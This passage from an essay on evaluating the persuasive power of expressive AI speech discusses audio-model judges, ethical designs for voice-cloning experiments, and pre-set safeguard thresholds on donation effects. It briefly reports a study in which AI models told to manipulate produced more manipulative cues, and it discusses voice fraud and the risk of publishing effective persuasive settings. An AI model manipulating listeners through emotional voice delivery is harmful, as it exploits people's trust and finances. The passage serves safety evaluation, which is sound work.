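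Gemini's style judgments were correct 84% of the time when both recordings contained the same words, close to the human figure of 86%. When the words differed, its accuracy fell to 37%, while human accuracy hardly changed. The model could therefore help to check, in a matched-text experiment, that an expressive reading sounds more expressive than a flat reading of the same script, but it would be a poor choice for comparing two unscripted phone calls.

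*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) found a similar limitation. Models heard a user speak and chose the reply that suited the user's emotion. When Gemini 3 Pro heard the same sentence spoken with two different emotions and matched each version to a reply, it was right 91% of the time. When it heard only one version, as a judge normally would, it was right 65% of the time. The median person scored 63% on that task, so people found it hard too. On longer conversations, however, people scored about 90% and every model scored close to chance.

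One possible reason is that audio models can encode prosody internally but give it too little weight in their answers, a problem that *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines. Adding audio to a transcript does not always improve a model's judgement either. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested models as judges of spoken conversations that contained one unsafe turn. The audio carried evidence that the transcript lacked, but combining the two interfered with some models' judgement.

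A developer also needs to check that a benchmark tests hearing. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) sorts 92 audio tasks by the evidence they require and finds that the words usually suffice for 36 of them. It also describes replacing the original recording with a synthetic reading of the same words to see whether the model's accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the speaker's voice.

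Most of these audits used models that Google and OpenAI have since replaced, and newer ones may judge tone better. But a model could correctly label a voice as anxious without being able to predict whether anxiety makes people donate. In Akbulut and colleagues' text-based studies on public policy, an instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it did not change beliefs or behaviour significantly more than a milder instruction did. Counting frightened or urgent voices could be just as misleading as a measure of persuasion.

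Using a speech model as a simulated listener is also difficult. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether voice systems change their actions in response to sounds that their transcripts leave out. Eleven of 23 systems did, but only one of seven commercial real-time agents did. A simulated listener built on one of the other six might ignore an urgent tone that would sway a person.

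For now, audio models are best used to check recordings and to pick promising voices for human tests. After several experiments with people, researchers could train a judge on some of the results and see how well it predicts the rest. If it predicted donations accurately for new voices and messages, it could replace many human listeners.

### Distress and familiar voices

A charity appeal can use a sad or urgent voice without much risk to the listener, but a test of how parents respond to a crying child could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Akbulut and colleagues state that researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment, so their studies used small bonuses and invented products to stand in for serious losses. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the studies. Participants afterwards watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a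 quiz about it.

Researchers testing delivery could follow that approach by telling people in advance that they might hear persuasive or emotional synthetic speech, without saying when. Velez and colleagues similarly warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Such a warning would probably lower the measured effect, so a developer should allow for it when setting a threshold.

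Cloning a relative's voice needs stricter rules because it involves the relative as well as the listener. The relative would have to agree to the cloning and to the exact script, and the researchers should delete the clone afterwards. The request should be harmless, such as reading out a number the researchers supplied earlier. A mildly worried voice saying "I'm locked out, can you give me the code?" would test familiarity and emotion together without suggesting that anyone was hurt. The study should exclude people who have recently been bereaved or defrauded, and it should start with a small group so the researchers can stop if listeners become upset.

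No ethical experiment will reproduce five hours of terror over a fake kidnapping, so researchers will have to extrapolate from mild cases. They may underestimate the voice's effect, because real panic could make it far stronger, or overestimate it, because the story alone could be so frightening that the voice makes no difference.

Publishing the results also carries a risk, because a list of the voice settings that raise the most money would be useful to a scammer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the study of experts, does not share most transcripts from such work, partly because someone could train a persuasion model on transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects. Researchers could publish the size of an effect and the method behind it but keep the most effective recordings and settings private.

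### What should trigger a safeguard

Developers should set the threshold before they see the results, or a disappointing figure will be easy to explain away. The threshold should be based on what listeners do, because their ratings and opinions can suggest an effect in the wrong direction. For example, a company might commit to new safeguards if expressive speech raises donations by at least 5 percentage points over flat speech and the confidence interval excludes zero. With 1,864 people hearing each kind of speech, an observed difference of 5 points would have a confidence interval of about 2 to 8 points. The 5-point threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk, and another company could defend a different one.

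The threshold should be lower for the effect on weak arguments. A lively voice that helps people understand good medical advice may benefit them, and restricting it would do harm. If the same voice mainly makes bad arguments more persuasive, the developer has a much better reason to limit it. A test with weak arguments about money would be especially relevant to sales calls and fraud.

A developer's response should depend on the evaluation's result. If the effect is moderate, the developer could restrict pleading or alarmed tones when an assistant asks for money, votes or personal information, while leaving them available for fiction. It could also add a monitor that analyzes the audio of these conversations as well as the transcript. A larger effect, particularly one that lasted in live conversation, would justify limiting the most expressive settings to customers the developer has vetted.

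None of these results would by itself show that a model had reached the severe level of harm in Google's framework. Showing that would also require estimates of how many people the voice would reach, what they stood to lose, and how much the new model adds to the voices criminals can already obtain. A 5-point effect on a £1 donation is a reason to make those estimates.

A developer should also decide in advance which results would justify relying on transcripts. If the confidence intervals excluded an effect of 2 points on opinions and 5 on donations, for weak arguments as well as strong ones, the developer could reasonably rely on transcripts for that family of voices. Finding no statistically significant effect would not be enough. The developer should repeat the test when it adds new emotional controls or starts training a voice on how listeners behave.
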